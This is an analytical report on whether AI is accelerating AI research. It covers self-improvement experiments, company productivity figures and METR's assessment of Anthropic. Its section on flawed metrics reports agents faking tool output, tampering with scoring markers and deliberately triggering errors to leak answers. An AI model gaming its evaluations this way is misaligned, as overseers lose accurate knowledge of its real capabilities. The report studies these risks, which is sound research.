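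Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that the gap between benchmark-based estimates and performance on real work is enormous. Forecasters sometimes use a model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index to estimate its time horizon on METR's tasks. At an 80% success rate, these estimates are 33 times as long as the horizons OpenAI reported for its internal work, and 41 times as long as Google's. However, the comparison uses estimated horizons instead of METR's own measurements, and some tasks employees gave to AI may have been impossible for anyone.

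Even a 33-fold gap between the horizons on the benchmark and on real work would not rule out a sudden jump if the gap stayed constant. If both horizons doubled every 3.6 months, the one on real work would reach any given length about 18 months after the one on the benchmark. Naam also argues that the gap is widening, because OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than the forecasts implied. This objection is more serious, but four months of data from one company are not enough to establish a trend.

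### From one person to a whole organisation

Suppose a trial correctly shows that AI doubles the speed of programming, and a researcher spends 40% of the week programming. A week's work then takes 80% as long, so the researcher is 1.25 times as productive. The laboratory may gain less, because its researchers still wait for training runs and share the same chips, or it may gain more, because agents can work through the night on projects that nobody had time for.

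Randomising individual tasks cannot reveal these wider effects. If AI produces so much code that every change waits longer for review, tasks done without AI are delayed too, so a comparison of the two groups shows no loss even though the whole project has slowed down. If AI gives the project better shared tools, both groups benefit, and the comparison does not show that either. Researchers can survey staff about such effects, but the developers in the 2025 trial could not tell whether AI had made even their own tasks faster or slower.

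A direct measurement would require similar organisations to work with and without AI for many months. METR already has trouble finding individual developers who will do half of their tasks without AI, and a company competing to build the best model would have far more to lose by working without it.

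## Experiments in which AI systems improve themselves

It is hard to experiment on whole companies, but researchers can build small self-improvement loops and observe them. Such a loop is closed if an AI system changes itself, the next version inherits the change, and the changed version is better at making the next change. A system that meets only the first two conditions can keep getting better at its tasks without getting better at improving itself.

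An AI system can change a model's scaffolding, its weights (the numbers it learns in training), or the research process that trains its successor. Only a change to the research process requires another training run before it takes effect.

Gains that grow or stay level from round to round could support an explosion, but shrinking gains could not unless the rounds shortened faster than the gains shrank. Benchmark scores can hide the pattern because they can't exceed 100%. Going from 90% to 95% halves the number of failures, just as going from 50% to 75% does.

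### Changing the software around a model

*Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) started with a simple programming agent that could run commands and edit files. In each of 80 rounds, an agent studied records of its own test results, proposed a new feature and rewrote its own code to add it. The system kept an archive of working versions, any of which could produce the next one. The best version solved 50% of the tasks on SWE-bench, up from 20%. On Polyglot, a benchmark with several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%.

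For comparison, Zhang and colleagues ran a version in which the original agent wrote all the changes. Its gains tapered off quickly, while the full system continued to improve. This is the best experimental evidence so far for the third condition. But the underlying model and the rules for choosing which agent to modify never changed. The starting agent was also deliberately basic. The final one was about as good as the best human-designed open-source agent and worse than the best commercial ones, so the gains may mostly have come from catching up with known methods. Zhang and colleagues leave open whether a longer run would have produced further gains.

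An agent with a high score is not necessarily good at producing successors. A later system, the Huxley-Gödel Machine, therefore judges agents by the success of their descendants, according to the survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026). Other systems, such as Hyperagents and Gödel Agent, can also edit the procedure they use to modify themselves (*Hyper Algorithm Design Agent*, 2026).

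The company Weco AI tested the third condition more directly, with a system called AIDE². *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes an eight-day run in which one research agent repeatedly rewrote the code of another. The rewritten agent then worked on machine-learning, algorithm and agent-design tasks with a fixed budget. The system kept a rewrite only if its results on hidden data beat the best so far. It accepted seven of 99 proposals, and the score rose from 0.703 to 0.778. An agent that Weco's staff had developed over two years scored 0.749. Two other runs accepted only two and four rewrites.

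Five of the seven improvements came in the first 47 steps and two in the remaining 52. Chance alone could produce this apparent slowdown. If 100 versions had random grades, on average about four would beat every earlier version, and most of those would come early. The three runs averaged 4.3 improvements.

Better evidence comes from four benchmarks that weren't used to choose the rewrites. The final agent beat the original on all four, and matched or beat the one Weco's staff had developed. But the version from step 47 beat the final one on two of them, so the second half of the run brought no clear overall gain. Some of the improvements also have a limit. For example, the final agent's prompts were up to about 50 times shorter than the original's, which leaves little more to cut.

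In this run, the agent developed by Weco's staff wrote all the rewrites, so the improved agent never worked on improving itself. Srikanth and colleagues therefore ran what they call an ignition test. They had the version from step 47 write the rewrites and compared it with the staff-developed agent, in three runs of 50 steps each. The average final grades were 0.780 and 0.782. The improved agent approached its final grade after about 20 steps instead of 40, but Srikanth and colleagues consider the result inconclusive with so few runs. Matching an agent that took two years to develop could still be a big improvement on the version the loop started from, but they did not test that version in the same role.

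### Changing a model's weights

Developers normally change a model's weights with gradient descent, an automatic procedure that adjusts them to reduce errors. In *Recursive Self-Editing*, Zhang and Li (2026) had an open model with 27 billion parameters write programs that changed its weights directly. In each round, the model answered 500 mathematics problems. It could then compare its internal activity on right and wrong answers before writing eight possible edits. The system tested each edit on 500 hidden problems, with four answers per problem. It merged the best edit into the model, which then wrote the next round of edits.

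| Round | Gain on the hidden problems (percentage points) | Extra correct answers out of 2,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.20 | 24 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 10 |
| 3 | 0.10 | 2 |
| 4 | 0.70 | 14 |
| 5 | 0.00 | 0 |

On 500 separate problems, accuracy rose from 76.30% to 77.75%, or 29 more correct answers out of 2,000. The gains mostly shrank, but differences this small could be luck, and choosing the best of eight edits makes it more likely that a lucky one is chosen. This loop meets the first two conditions. To test the third, Zhang and Li would have needed a comparison in which the original model wrote every edit.

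*Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights* (Fan, He and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger gain. A different 27-billion-parameter model edited its own weights and raised its accuracy on unseen mathematics problems by 6.6 percentage points, from 57.2% to 63.8%. But every session began with the original weights, so no gain carried over to the next. The model submitted an edit in three of eight sessions, and each edit was better than the one before, though three unrelated edits would come out in that order one time in six.

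The largest gain came from one small change applied throughout the model. Afterward, fewer answers hit the length limit before reaching a conclusion. Once a model has fixed a fault like this, it has to find a different one to improve further.

Smaller models in the same family failed. The one with 2 billion parameters made no edit, and the one with 9 billion reduced its own accuracy from 47.5% to zero. If this ability appears only above a certain size, experiments on small models could underestimate what large ones can do. But Fan and colleagues ran very few sessions with the smaller models, so the pattern is uncertain.

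An AI system that changes both its weights and its scaffolding can achieve more than one that changes either alone. *The State of Recursive Self-Improvement*, an online review, describes a system called SIA that reached 50% on a legal classification task by changing its scaffolding and 70% once it could also train its weights. These scores come from the same tasks that guided the changes, so they don't show whether the gains carry over to other work.

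### Changing how models are trained

Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve uses Gemini models to propose changes to a program. Automatic tests score the results, and the best versions become the starting points for more changes. Google DeepMind (2025) announced that AlphaEvolve had made an important calculation in the training of later Gemini models 23% faster, which shortened the whole training process by 1%.

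These figures imply that the calculation took only about 5% of training time, so even making it instant would have saved no more. If software efficiency triples every year, a 1% saving is worth about three days of ordinary progress. A year later, Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) reported that the system had become a regular tool for designing the company's AI chips, but gave no new figure for Gemini's training. The public figures are therefore too few to show a trend. The update also reports that the payments company Klarna used AlphaEvolve to double the training speed of one of its largest models. Gains may be much larger where fewer experts have already optimised the code.

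In March 2026, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy had an agent try to improve the training program of a small language model, in an experiment he called autoresearch. The agent ran about 700 experiments in two days and found about 20 changes that helped, according to Fortune (2026). According to gu-log's *Agents Can Tune Neural Nets Now?* (2026), all 20 also worked when combined on a model with twice as many layers, cutting training time by 11%, from 2.02 to 1.80 hours.

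By the same conversion, an 11% saving equals more than five weeks of ordinary progress. But the project was young and still had easy improvements left. Earlier changes had already cut the time by a third from the 3.04 hours of the first leaderboard entry in late January. The agent also improved a different, much weaker model rather than itself, and was no better at research afterwards.

Prime Intellect, an AI company, ran a similar search on a much larger scale, with about 10,000 runs in a public contest to train a small model efficiently. The agents were very good at adjusting settings and combining known methods, but they struggled to come up with new ideas and needed new records set by people to keep improving. Some spent hours trying variations of the same settings. Unless better models overcome this weakness, this kind of loop would slow down once it had used up the available human ideas.

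### The cost of checking changes

Testing whether a change helps often takes far more resources than proposing it. AIDE² used much more of its resources to test a rewrite than to write it. In each round, Zhang and Li's system had to grade 16,000 answers to compare eight edits. A single run of the Darwin Gödel Machine on SWE-bench took about two weeks, even though only the most promising agents attempted more than 60 tasks.

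Smaller gains are harder to verify. Suppose two versions of an agent attempt separate sets of tasks, and each succeeds about half the time. Detecting a 10-point difference with reasonable confidence takes about 200 tasks per version, and detecting a 1-point difference takes about 20,000. Giving both versions the same tasks lowers these numbers, but halving the gain still quadruples the number of tasks needed. Without enough tests, a loop may accept a harmful change and build on it. Srikanth and colleagues warn that one such mistake can derail the rest of the search.

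Checking therefore increases the compute needed for experiments, but the self-improvement loops tested so far are too small to show how much this would slow automated research at a company.

### Exploiting flawed metrics

A self-improvement loop can also raise its score without making the system better. According to *The State of Recursive Self-Improvement*, logs from the Darwin Gödel Machine show agents faking tool output and tampering with markers used in scoring. In another test, the Meta-Agent Challenge, an agent wrote a program that failed on purpose so that its error messages would reveal the correct answers.

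Such behaviour need not get worse as a loop continues. Srikanth and colleagues tested their agents on writing kernels, small programs that run on AI chips. They counted cases in which a kernel was fast in an isolated test but lost much of that advantage when used to train a real model. The rate fell from 55% for the original agent to 32% for the final one, although there were only 38 cases. AIDE² chose its rewrites using hidden data, which may have helped, but the researchers did not identify the cause.

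The final agent also repaired one of the scoring programs, which had marked every test case as failed whenever any one failed. The repair was useful, but it may account for some of the rise in the agent's grade, and an agent that can repair a test may also be able to make it easier to pass.

People still do much of the work to prevent and find these problems. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) describes using AlphaEvolve to design detectors that read a model's internal activity. This closed about half the gap between a simple detector and the best possible one. But results on new data lagged behind the score AlphaEvolve was optimising, and researchers had to find out why between runs. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) reports that experts spent many months working out the goals and constraints that would guide AlphaEvolve to valid solutions. If each new problem needs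 this much preparation, faster agents alone will not make the whole process much faster.

### From small loops to a frontier laboratory

Some improvements transfer to larger or stronger models. Zhang and colleagues found that the newer Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved 59.5% of SWE-bench tasks in the best agent from the Darwin Gödel Machine, compared with 19.0% in the original agent. Participants in a public contest to train a 124-million-parameter model invented the Muon optimiser, a method for updating weights during training. Developers later used it to train the much larger models Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5 (METR, 2026). METR cautions that tricks which help only small models probably won't transfer.

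These experiments could lead us to either underestimate or overestimate how quickly a frontier laboratory would progress. Most small loops keep the same underlying model, so they exhaust the improvements it can find. A laboratory regularly replaces its model with a better one, which may find improvements that the old one missed. A plateau in a small loop is therefore weak evidence that a laboratory's progress would also level off. But small loops often start with poorly optimised software and can test a change within minutes or hours, whereas a laboratory has already made many of the easy improvements and its main training runs take months.

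Small experiments can test the third condition cheaply by giving the original and improved systems the same improvement task many times. But they cannot measure r for a whole laboratory, because they leave out most of its research and the training of a new frontier model. Measuring r at that scale would require comparing how much each of several generations of large models contributes to the next, and only a few companies have the models, chips and internal records to do it.

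## What AI companies report about their own research

In 2026 Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each published figures about their own research. Some measure code volume, the amount of code people and AI systems produce together. Others measure the automated share, the fraction of the work that AI does. Neither measure is the same as researcher uplift or a progress speed-up.

Suppose a company's researchers spend half their time programming. If they write as much code as before and AI agents add nine times that amount in useless code, code volume rises tenfold and AI writes 90% of the code, but no extra research gets done. If AI instead takes over 90% of the researchers' programming, code volume stays the same and AI again writes 90% of the code. But a week's work now takes 55% as long, so researcher uplift is about 1.8. Overall progress would speed up by less, because it also depends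 on chips. In the example of the hypothetical laboratory, an uplift of 2 made overall progress only 1.17 times as fast.

### Anthropic

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that by May 2026 Claude was writing more than 80% of the code merged into the company's codebase, up from a few percent before February 2025. Anthropic's leaders have given figures of 90% or more, which also count scripts and experimental code. *RSI Is the New AGI* reports that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, gave a similar figure in April for code that AI had written or helped to write.

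In the second quarter of 2026, the typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic considers this "almost certainly an overstatement" of the productivity gain, because it measures the quantity of code and not its quality. Review has become a bottleneck because people now review code more slowly than Claude writes it.

Anthropic later reported a figure that covers more than code. In a September report cited by Chan and colleagues, it said that AI completed 1% of research and development work with only high-level human supervision in March 2026, and 26% in August. If the other 74% still took people as long as before, the work would be at most 1.35 times as fast. The gain could be larger, because AI also helps with much of that 74%, or smaller, if some of the 26% is work that nobody would otherwise have done. The rise matters more than the level, because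 at five percentage points a month the share would approach 100% in late 2027. However, five months of data are weak evidence of how hard the last tasks will be.

Anthropic's own tests show the largest gains where the goal is fixed. With each new model, the company measures how much Claude can speed up a small AI training program. The average speedup rose from about 3-fold in May 2025 to about 52-fold in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach 4-fold. Anthropic warns that the speedup depends on how inefficient the starting code is. In the weak-to-strong experiment described earlier, two researchers closed 23% of the gap between the weak supervisor and the best possible result in about a week. The agents closed 97% of the gap in 800 hours of combined work, but their method did not carry over cleanly to production-scale models.

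Anthropic also tested research judgement. It found 129 moments when a researcher working with Claude had taken a wrong turn, showed various models the work up to that point, and asked them to propose the next step. A separate Claude, given the session's outcome, compared the answers with the researcher's choice. The best model's win rate rose from 51% in November 2025 to 64% in April 2026. On 127 other occasions, when the researcher had chosen well, the models won only about 20% of the comparisons. At those rates, always following the model would beat the researcher only if more than two thirds of the researcher's decisions were wrong turns, so the models could not yet have replaced the researchers' judgement.

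### OpenAI

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (6 September 2026) announced that the company had reached its goal of an automated "research intern". OpenAI uses the term for a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The company aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

By mid-August, agents in OpenAI's research organisation were running for a total of 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every workday of human labour. Before June, their total running time had been less than the staff's total working time. The median researcher used more than $600 worth of AI a day at the prices outside customers pay, and the top tenth used more than $7,000. These figures don't measure how much the researchers get from the AI, because an agent can do a person's daily work in ten minutes or spend eight hours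 on a mistake.

The number of experiments per person running them at OpenAI reached a record in August, but the company's computing power had also grown a great deal, so AI may not be the only cause. Agents' success rate rose between January and July, yet more than half of their successes on tasks that would take a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention. Very little of what the agents wrote was high-level planning. OpenAI believes that agents are "meaningfully accelerating research progress", but expects the overall pace of research to rise less than these measures. It does not estimate either uplift or the speed-up in progress.

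In August, OpenAI restricted work on its Astra model for security reasons, and the computing power used for reinforcement learning on Astra-class models fell by 59% in a week. Researchers moved other work onto the chips quickly enough to make up for about 85% of the drop, so they evidently had plenty of experiments waiting for chips. This could happen because AI helps people produce ideas faster than the company can test them, but it would also happen at any laboratory where chips are scarce.

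### Google DeepMind's two statements

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) found "no significant end-to-end acceleration" of AI research, although AI was automating some parts of the research with people still involved. According to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026), Google's internal capabilities index had risen at a steady rate. Argon, the first Gemini 4 model, scored above the trend, which Google attributed to more computing power and organisational investment.

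AI made 91.3% of Google's code changes, but about 88% of changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. According to the Chinese technology site Huxiu's *AI 开始“自我改进”，我们真的完了……吗？* (2026), a change counted as autonomous if a person gave the AI fewer than three rounds of instructions, and 11.9% met this standard. The remaining 88.1% includes changes for which someone typed three short replies as well as those for which someone rewrote a core part of the program, so the figure does not show how much human work remained. We also cannot compare it with Anthropic's 26%, which refers to research and development work rather than code changes.

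On 29 November, the head of Google DeepMind, Koray Kavukcuoglu, told the Financial Times that recursive self-improvement was a major factor in the quality and faster release of the Gemini 4 models. *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself* (Faisal, 2026) reports that he was referring to AI systems that help people design models, generate training data and find faults. He did not claim that the process runs without people.

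Both statements can be true. AI can be a major factor in progress without speeding it up, for example if its labour only makes up for ideas getting harder to find. The statements also cover different periods, since Google released three more Gemini 4 models after the October report. The four releases within five weeks are weak evidence of faster progress, because models in the same family can share most of their research.

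The explanations are harder to reconcile. In October, Google attributed Argon's unusually high score to computing power and investment, whereas Kavukcuoglu attributed gains across a series that includes Argon to self-improvement. He may have meant that AI made an important contribution to work that would have gone well anyway. Scores for the three later models on the same internal index would show whether the pace of improvement has changed since October.

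### From code output to researcher uplift

A standard economic model can turn Anthropic's eightfold increase in code into an estimate of how much more research gets done, even though the increase seems like a crude measure. The estimate hardly depends on one of the model's least certain quantities.

Suppose that researchers spent a share s of their time programming before AI, and that AI makes programming c times as fast but helps with nothing else. The elasticity of substitution, σ, now describes how easily extra code can make up for a shortage of other work, such as thinking and interpreting results. If researchers divide their time as productively as possible, then:

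U = (s · c^(σ−1) + 1 − s)^(1/(σ−1))

M = c^σ · U^(1−σ)

U is researcher uplift, and M is the factor by which code output has grown, which is 8 at Anthropic. In the Cobb–Douglas case (σ = 1), researchers keep spending the same share of their time on code, so c, the speedup per hour of coding, is also 8. Uplift is then 8^s, where s is the share of their time they used to spend programming. If that share was half, uplift is the square root of 8, or about 2.8. The table shows the results for other elasticities.

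| Elasticity (σ) | Speed-up of programming (c) | Time now spent programming | Researcher uplift (U) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 23-fold | 17% | 2.7 |
| 1 | 8-fold | 50% | 2.8 |
| 2 | 4.8-fold | 83% | 2.9 |

Uplift barely changes with σ because two effects cancel out. If extra code is of little use without other work, researchers spend less time programming, so they can produce eight times as much code only if AI has made programming extremely fast. That frees a lot of time for everything else. If extra code is very useful, they spend more time programming, so a smaller speed-up is enough to explain the same output. Near σ = 1, the effect of σ on uplift is proportional to ½ · ln(M) − 1, which is zero when M equals e², or about 7.4. Anthropic's figure of 8 happens to be close to this.

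The observed output also rules out the most pessimistic case, in which code is useless without a fixed amount of other work (σ = 0). In that case, researchers who used to spend half their time programming could at most double their code, however much AI sped up programming.

The estimate depends heavily on s, the share of their time that researchers used to spend programming. In the Cobb–Douglas case, uplift is 1.9 if that share was 30% and 4.3 if it was 70%. The eightfold figure also covers engineers who write commercial products, whose output may have grown more than that of researchers.

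A line of code may also be worth less than it was in 2024. In METR's early-2025 trial, developers wrote somewhere between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines for tasks on which they could use AI. If AI doubles the number of lines needed for the same function, the real increase at Anthropic is fourfold and uplift falls from 2.8 to 2. If half of the remaining code does nothing for research, uplift falls to 1.4. The second correction may be too large, because each extra line in the model is already worth less than the one before.

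AI may also speed up work on unimportant code the most. Suppose programmers used to spend half their time on important code, and AI makes that work 2.4 times as fast and the rest 13.6 times as fast. Total output still rises eightfold, but uplift is 2.4 instead of 2.8.

Outside evidence gives some support to these doubts. Slashdot's *AI Coding Agents Generate More Code, But Not More Software* (2026) describes a study of more than 700 software firms in which agents greatly increased the amount of code written but not the amount of software released. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, guessed in October 2025 that engineers would be less than twice as productive even if AI wrote 90% of their code, because AI makes low-value code so easy to produce. In an earlier survey, Anthropic found that its staff would not otherwise have done 27% of the work they did with Claude.

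The model's assumption that people divide their time well is also questionable, since some may write more code because it has become fun. But the model leaves out AI's help with other work, which makes its estimate too low. If AI also made everything besides programming 1.5 times as fast, uplift would rise from 2.8 to 3.5. Eight times as much code is therefore decent evidence that uplift is well above 1, but not enough to determine whether it is 1.5 or 3.

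### Asking the staff

In March 2026, Anthropic polled 130 employees from its research teams on how much AI helped them. The median respondent estimated that with Mythos Preview, a new model at the time, they produced about four times as much as they would have without any AI, on the kinds of projects they would have worked on anyway. Anthropic thinks the true gain was somewhat lower.

Anthropic used an earlier staff survey in its February risk report, where it argued that the risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research was very low. In May, METR concluded that the survey provided little evidence about this risk, because it had too few respondents, its answer options were too coarse, its framing was poor, and people are bad at such estimates. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". METR pointed out that Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could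 speed up research substantially before automating it completely. METR still agreed that the risk was very low, based on other evidence such as its own tests of the model.

The March poll had far more respondents, but a larger sample does not correct an error that most people share. METR's own survey of 349 technical workers, from February to April 2026, suggests that people might be mistaking gains in speed for gains in value. Asked separately how much AI had increased the speed and the value of their work, respondents reported a median gain of 3-fold in speed but between 1.4-fold and 2-fold in value, depending on the wording.

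Gains in speed and value can differ because AI changes what people choose to do. Suppose someone spends a tenth of the week using AI to build a website that would have taken 30 times as long by hand. Without AI, the same week's work would have taken 3.9 weeks, but the website may be worth very little. If Anthropic's fourfold gain overstated the gain in value by as much as the speed answers in METR's survey did, the gain in value would be 1.9-fold to 2.7-fold. In its question, Anthropic tried to exclude work that people would not have done without AI, so this correction may be too large.

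Even the answers about value may be too high. METR examined the seven respondents who gave a figure of at least ten on two or more value questions. It could check the public work of two of them, and was confident that both had exaggerated. METR's own staff reported the smallest gains of any group, perhaps because they knew how badly developers had misjudged the effect of AI in the 2025 trial. METR recommends that AI companies ask about value instead of speed, and direct the questions to managers or people who study productivity.

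### What a true fourfold uplift would mean

In Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, Ryan Greenblatt takes the fourfold figure literally and works out what would follow. By his definition, a company has an uplift of 4 if it would be equally happy to keep its AI assistance or to lose all of it and have its staff do everything four times as fast, including meetings and thinking. This speedup is worth more than having four times as many staff, who would have to coordinate and might duplicate one another's work.

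Greenblatt assumes that the pace of software progress is proportional to uplift raised to the power of 0.55 when the supply of chips for experiments is unchanged. He attributes two thirds of AI progress to software and one third to growing training compute, which AI assistance does not affect. The table applies his formula to several values of uplift.

| Researcher uplift | Pace of software progress | Pace of overall progress |
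|---|---|---|
| 1.55 (Greenblatt's guess) | 1.3 | 1.2 |
| 2.8 (from code output) | 1.8 | 1.5 |
| 4 (Anthropic's poll) | 2.1 | 1.8 |
| 12 | 3.9 | 2.9 |
| 40 | 7.6 | 5.4 |

If the fourfold figure were right, Greenblatt would expect AI to match people at AI research in about two and a half years instead of five. Most of this change would come from learning that AI systems were already more capable than he had thought, not from faster progress. He considers a fourfold uplift very unlikely, and believes well-informed Anthropic employees would estimate an uplift closer to 1.5. But he has little confidence in his own estimate of 1.55, which he did not derive from measurements.

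Greenblatt also finds Anthropic's published reasoning hard to follow. The company estimated that doubling its overall pace of progress would take an uplift about ten times as large as the one it observed. If the observed uplift was 4, doubling the pace would take an uplift of about 40, but in his formula an uplift of 40 would make progress more than five times as fast. Even with an exponent of only 0.3, it would more than double the pace. Perhaps Anthropic did not believe that its staff were four times as productive in Greenblatt's sense. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reports that in August the company judged that AI had made its research significantly faster but not yet twice as fast.

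On Greenblatt's assumptions, making three years of progress in one year would require an uplift of slightly more than 12, and none of the company figures implies anything close to that. The figures do not rule out reaching it soon, because most describe the first half of 2026 or the summer, and the automated share was rising quickly.

### Reasons to overstate or understate

All three companies sell AI systems that write code, so their reports of productive staff also advertise their products, and can help attract investors and researchers. Anthropic has a political interest too, because evidence that self-improvement is close makes a law proposed by its chief executive, Dario Amodei, seem more urgent. According to Huxiu, Amodei proposed in November requiring companies to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to develop the next one. Axios' *Anthropic warns AI could soon help build its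 own successors* (2026) reports that the company planned to discuss recursive self-improvement with lawmakers.

Companies also have reasons to report less than they see. Detailed figures could show competitors which methods work, and OpenAI says it has to balance openness against protecting proprietary information. A large speed-up could also bring a company closer to its own limits. Anthropic treats a doubling of the pace of progress as a threshold in its risk assessments, and Google has critical capability levels for the acceleration and the automation of AI research.

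These pressures could explain why Google's safety report played down the role of AI, while the company's research chief emphasised it in a newspaper interview a few weeks later. They do not show that either statement was false.

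## METR's assessment of Anthropic

In the autumn of 2026, METR studied from inside Anthropic how fast the company's models were improving, which code counts and staff polls don't measure. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published on 5 November 2026, concluded that the company was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks, and that AI was now the main reason.

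### Access and payment

METR staff equal to about two and a half full-time people worked on the study from 12 August to 29 October. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that they interviewed about fifteen Anthropic employees and reviewed data on staff numbers and AI use. METR's own list of the data it reviewed, quoted in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), also includes measurements from the main training runs and from reinforcement learning, the training compute in each area, benchmark scores for unreleased models, and forecasts for a future model. METR did not ask to use the unreleased models itself.

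METR took no payment from Anthropic and is funded by donations, but it accepted free use of AI models, mostly for analysing the data. METR controlled its own methods and conclusions, though Anthropic could refuse individual requests and remove any non-public information from the published text. Partway through the assessment, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between capabilities and safety. METR also disclosed that one team member had discussed a job with Anthropic and turned down an offer. A colleague without that conflict reviewed that member's work.

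### Estimating the slope

The public part of the case relies on AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. This kind of index estimates an ability for every model and a difficulty for every benchmark, choosing the values that best explain all the scores. If enough models have been tested on more than one benchmark, the index can compare a new model with an old one even when the old one's benchmarks have become too easy.

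METR found that AECI scores rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. For unreleased models, it could use the date when most Anthropic employees got access. Graphs that a commenter on the forum LessWrong made from METR's data show a recent rise of about 29 points a year, which implies about 15 points a year before October 2025 (dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, gives several versions of the graphs).

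Anthropic therefore made roughly two years of progress in one year. The baseline for this estimate covers almost the same period as the one used to define the ordinary pace for a sudden jump. Two years of progress is well above the earlier trend but short of the several years that a sudden jump would require, though the upper end of the interval would come close.

The interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. According to Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, it leaves out uncertainty from the choice of models, and the result also depends on how difficult a benchmark's tasks are assumed to be. In a hypothetical case, a company's best model solves 50% of a benchmark's tasks at first, 70% a year later and 85% a year after that. If the tasks are spread evenly from easy to hard, ability rises only 0.75 times as fast in the second year as in the first. If most tasks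 are of middling difficulty, the two rates are about equal. If some tasks are vastly harder than the rest, the second year's rate can be 1.7 times the first's. When METR varied such assumptions, its estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of the alternatives fitted the data about equally well.

The estimate fell from 1.9 to 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. METR offers two explanations. The scores of Anthropic's earlier models may have been too low, which would make the later rise look too steep. In that case 1.4 is closer to the truth. Alternatively, 1.9 may be closer if Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than other companies do.

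Including the unreleased models raised the estimate from about 1.7, a figure Anthropic had published with an earlier model, to 1.9. Mowshowitz concedes that without them, the scores could show a single leap when Anthropic introduced its larger Mythos models, with the same pace before and after. The later, unreleased models scored too high to fit that pattern. When dprkay allowed for both a leap and a change in slope, the slope afterwards was still 1.63 times the old one, or 1.69 times if the faster period began ten weeks later.

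Most of the METR team settled on "about twice", based on the benchmarks and on evidence they could not publish. They would not have been surprised by 1.3 times or 3 times.

### Causes and redactions

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It thinks factors other than AI probably played a large part in late 2025, but guesses that AI now accounts for about 80% of the acceleration. If the pace is 1.9 times the old one, 80% of the extra 0.9 is about 0.7, so AI alone would bring the pace to about 1.7 times the old one. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) uses the same figure.

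According to Brinsa, one researcher said in the interviews that trying out an idea once took a day or two of programming, so some experiments never got done, and that the staff now test many more ideas. Another said hiring was probably the biggest cause of the speed-up. Anthropic's staff disagreed about how much of the speed-up was due to AI. They reported "signs of life" of autonomous work, but METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training without people.

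*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR also found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. A bottleneck could still exist, because shortages of chips or good ideas may become obvious only once other work has become much faster.

Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress, important intermediate measurements, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Readers can examine the AECI graph and compare the public models with outside benchmarks, but they can't check why METR ruled out training compute, how it arrived at 80%, or which bottlenecks it considered. In one published interview, a researcher favours an explanation for the acceleration other than AI, but that explanation is redacted.

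Anthropic said the redactions were meant to withhold information that could help other developers move faster. Its co-founder Sam McCandlish agreed with many of METR's conclusions and acknowledged that the redactions made them harder to check. The redacted evidence might strengthen METR's case, but METR writes that much of it had several plausible interpretations, so it is not decisive even for those who have seen it.

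### Anthropic's twofold threshold

Anthropic's safety policy treats "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI" as a warning threshold. According to *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026), the version in force since July 2026 sets two conditions for meeting it. First, overall capabilities must be improving, or Anthropic must expect them to improve, at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research. Second, the speedup must plausibly be due to AI automating research rather than to faster growth in computing power or other inputs.

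In its public risk report in August, Anthropic said AI had not yet made its research twice as fast. METR read the private version, where the central estimate of the speedup was just below a factor of 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated that one of the company's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

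METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the risk of a catastrophe from its models as of 15 July was low. But METR considers it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. The two judgements are compatible because the threshold is meant to give warning before the risk becomes high. Anthropic's tests could not settle whether the models had crossed it, because its best task-based evaluations had become too easy, as *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on Anthropic's report, points out.

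In the first week of November, Anthropic told prospective investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the redacted evidence, thinks the company has already met it. That is a reasonable reading of METR's central estimate, but it is uncertain because the policy refers to the fastest sustained rate, whereas METR used a nineteen-month average. A faster baseline would lower the ratio.

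### From a doubled pace to tenfold labour

Cotra argues that if AI has doubled the overall pace, it must have increased research labour much more than twofold. Her calculation has three steps.

1. *Software has to make up for chips.* If the growth of training compute has not changed, software must supply the whole acceleration. Let s be software's share of past progress, P the speed-up of overall progress, and S the speed-up of software progress. Then P = s·S + (1 − s). For P = 2, S is 2.5 if software's share was two thirds and 3 if it was half. Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3 to allow for uncertainty in METR's results.

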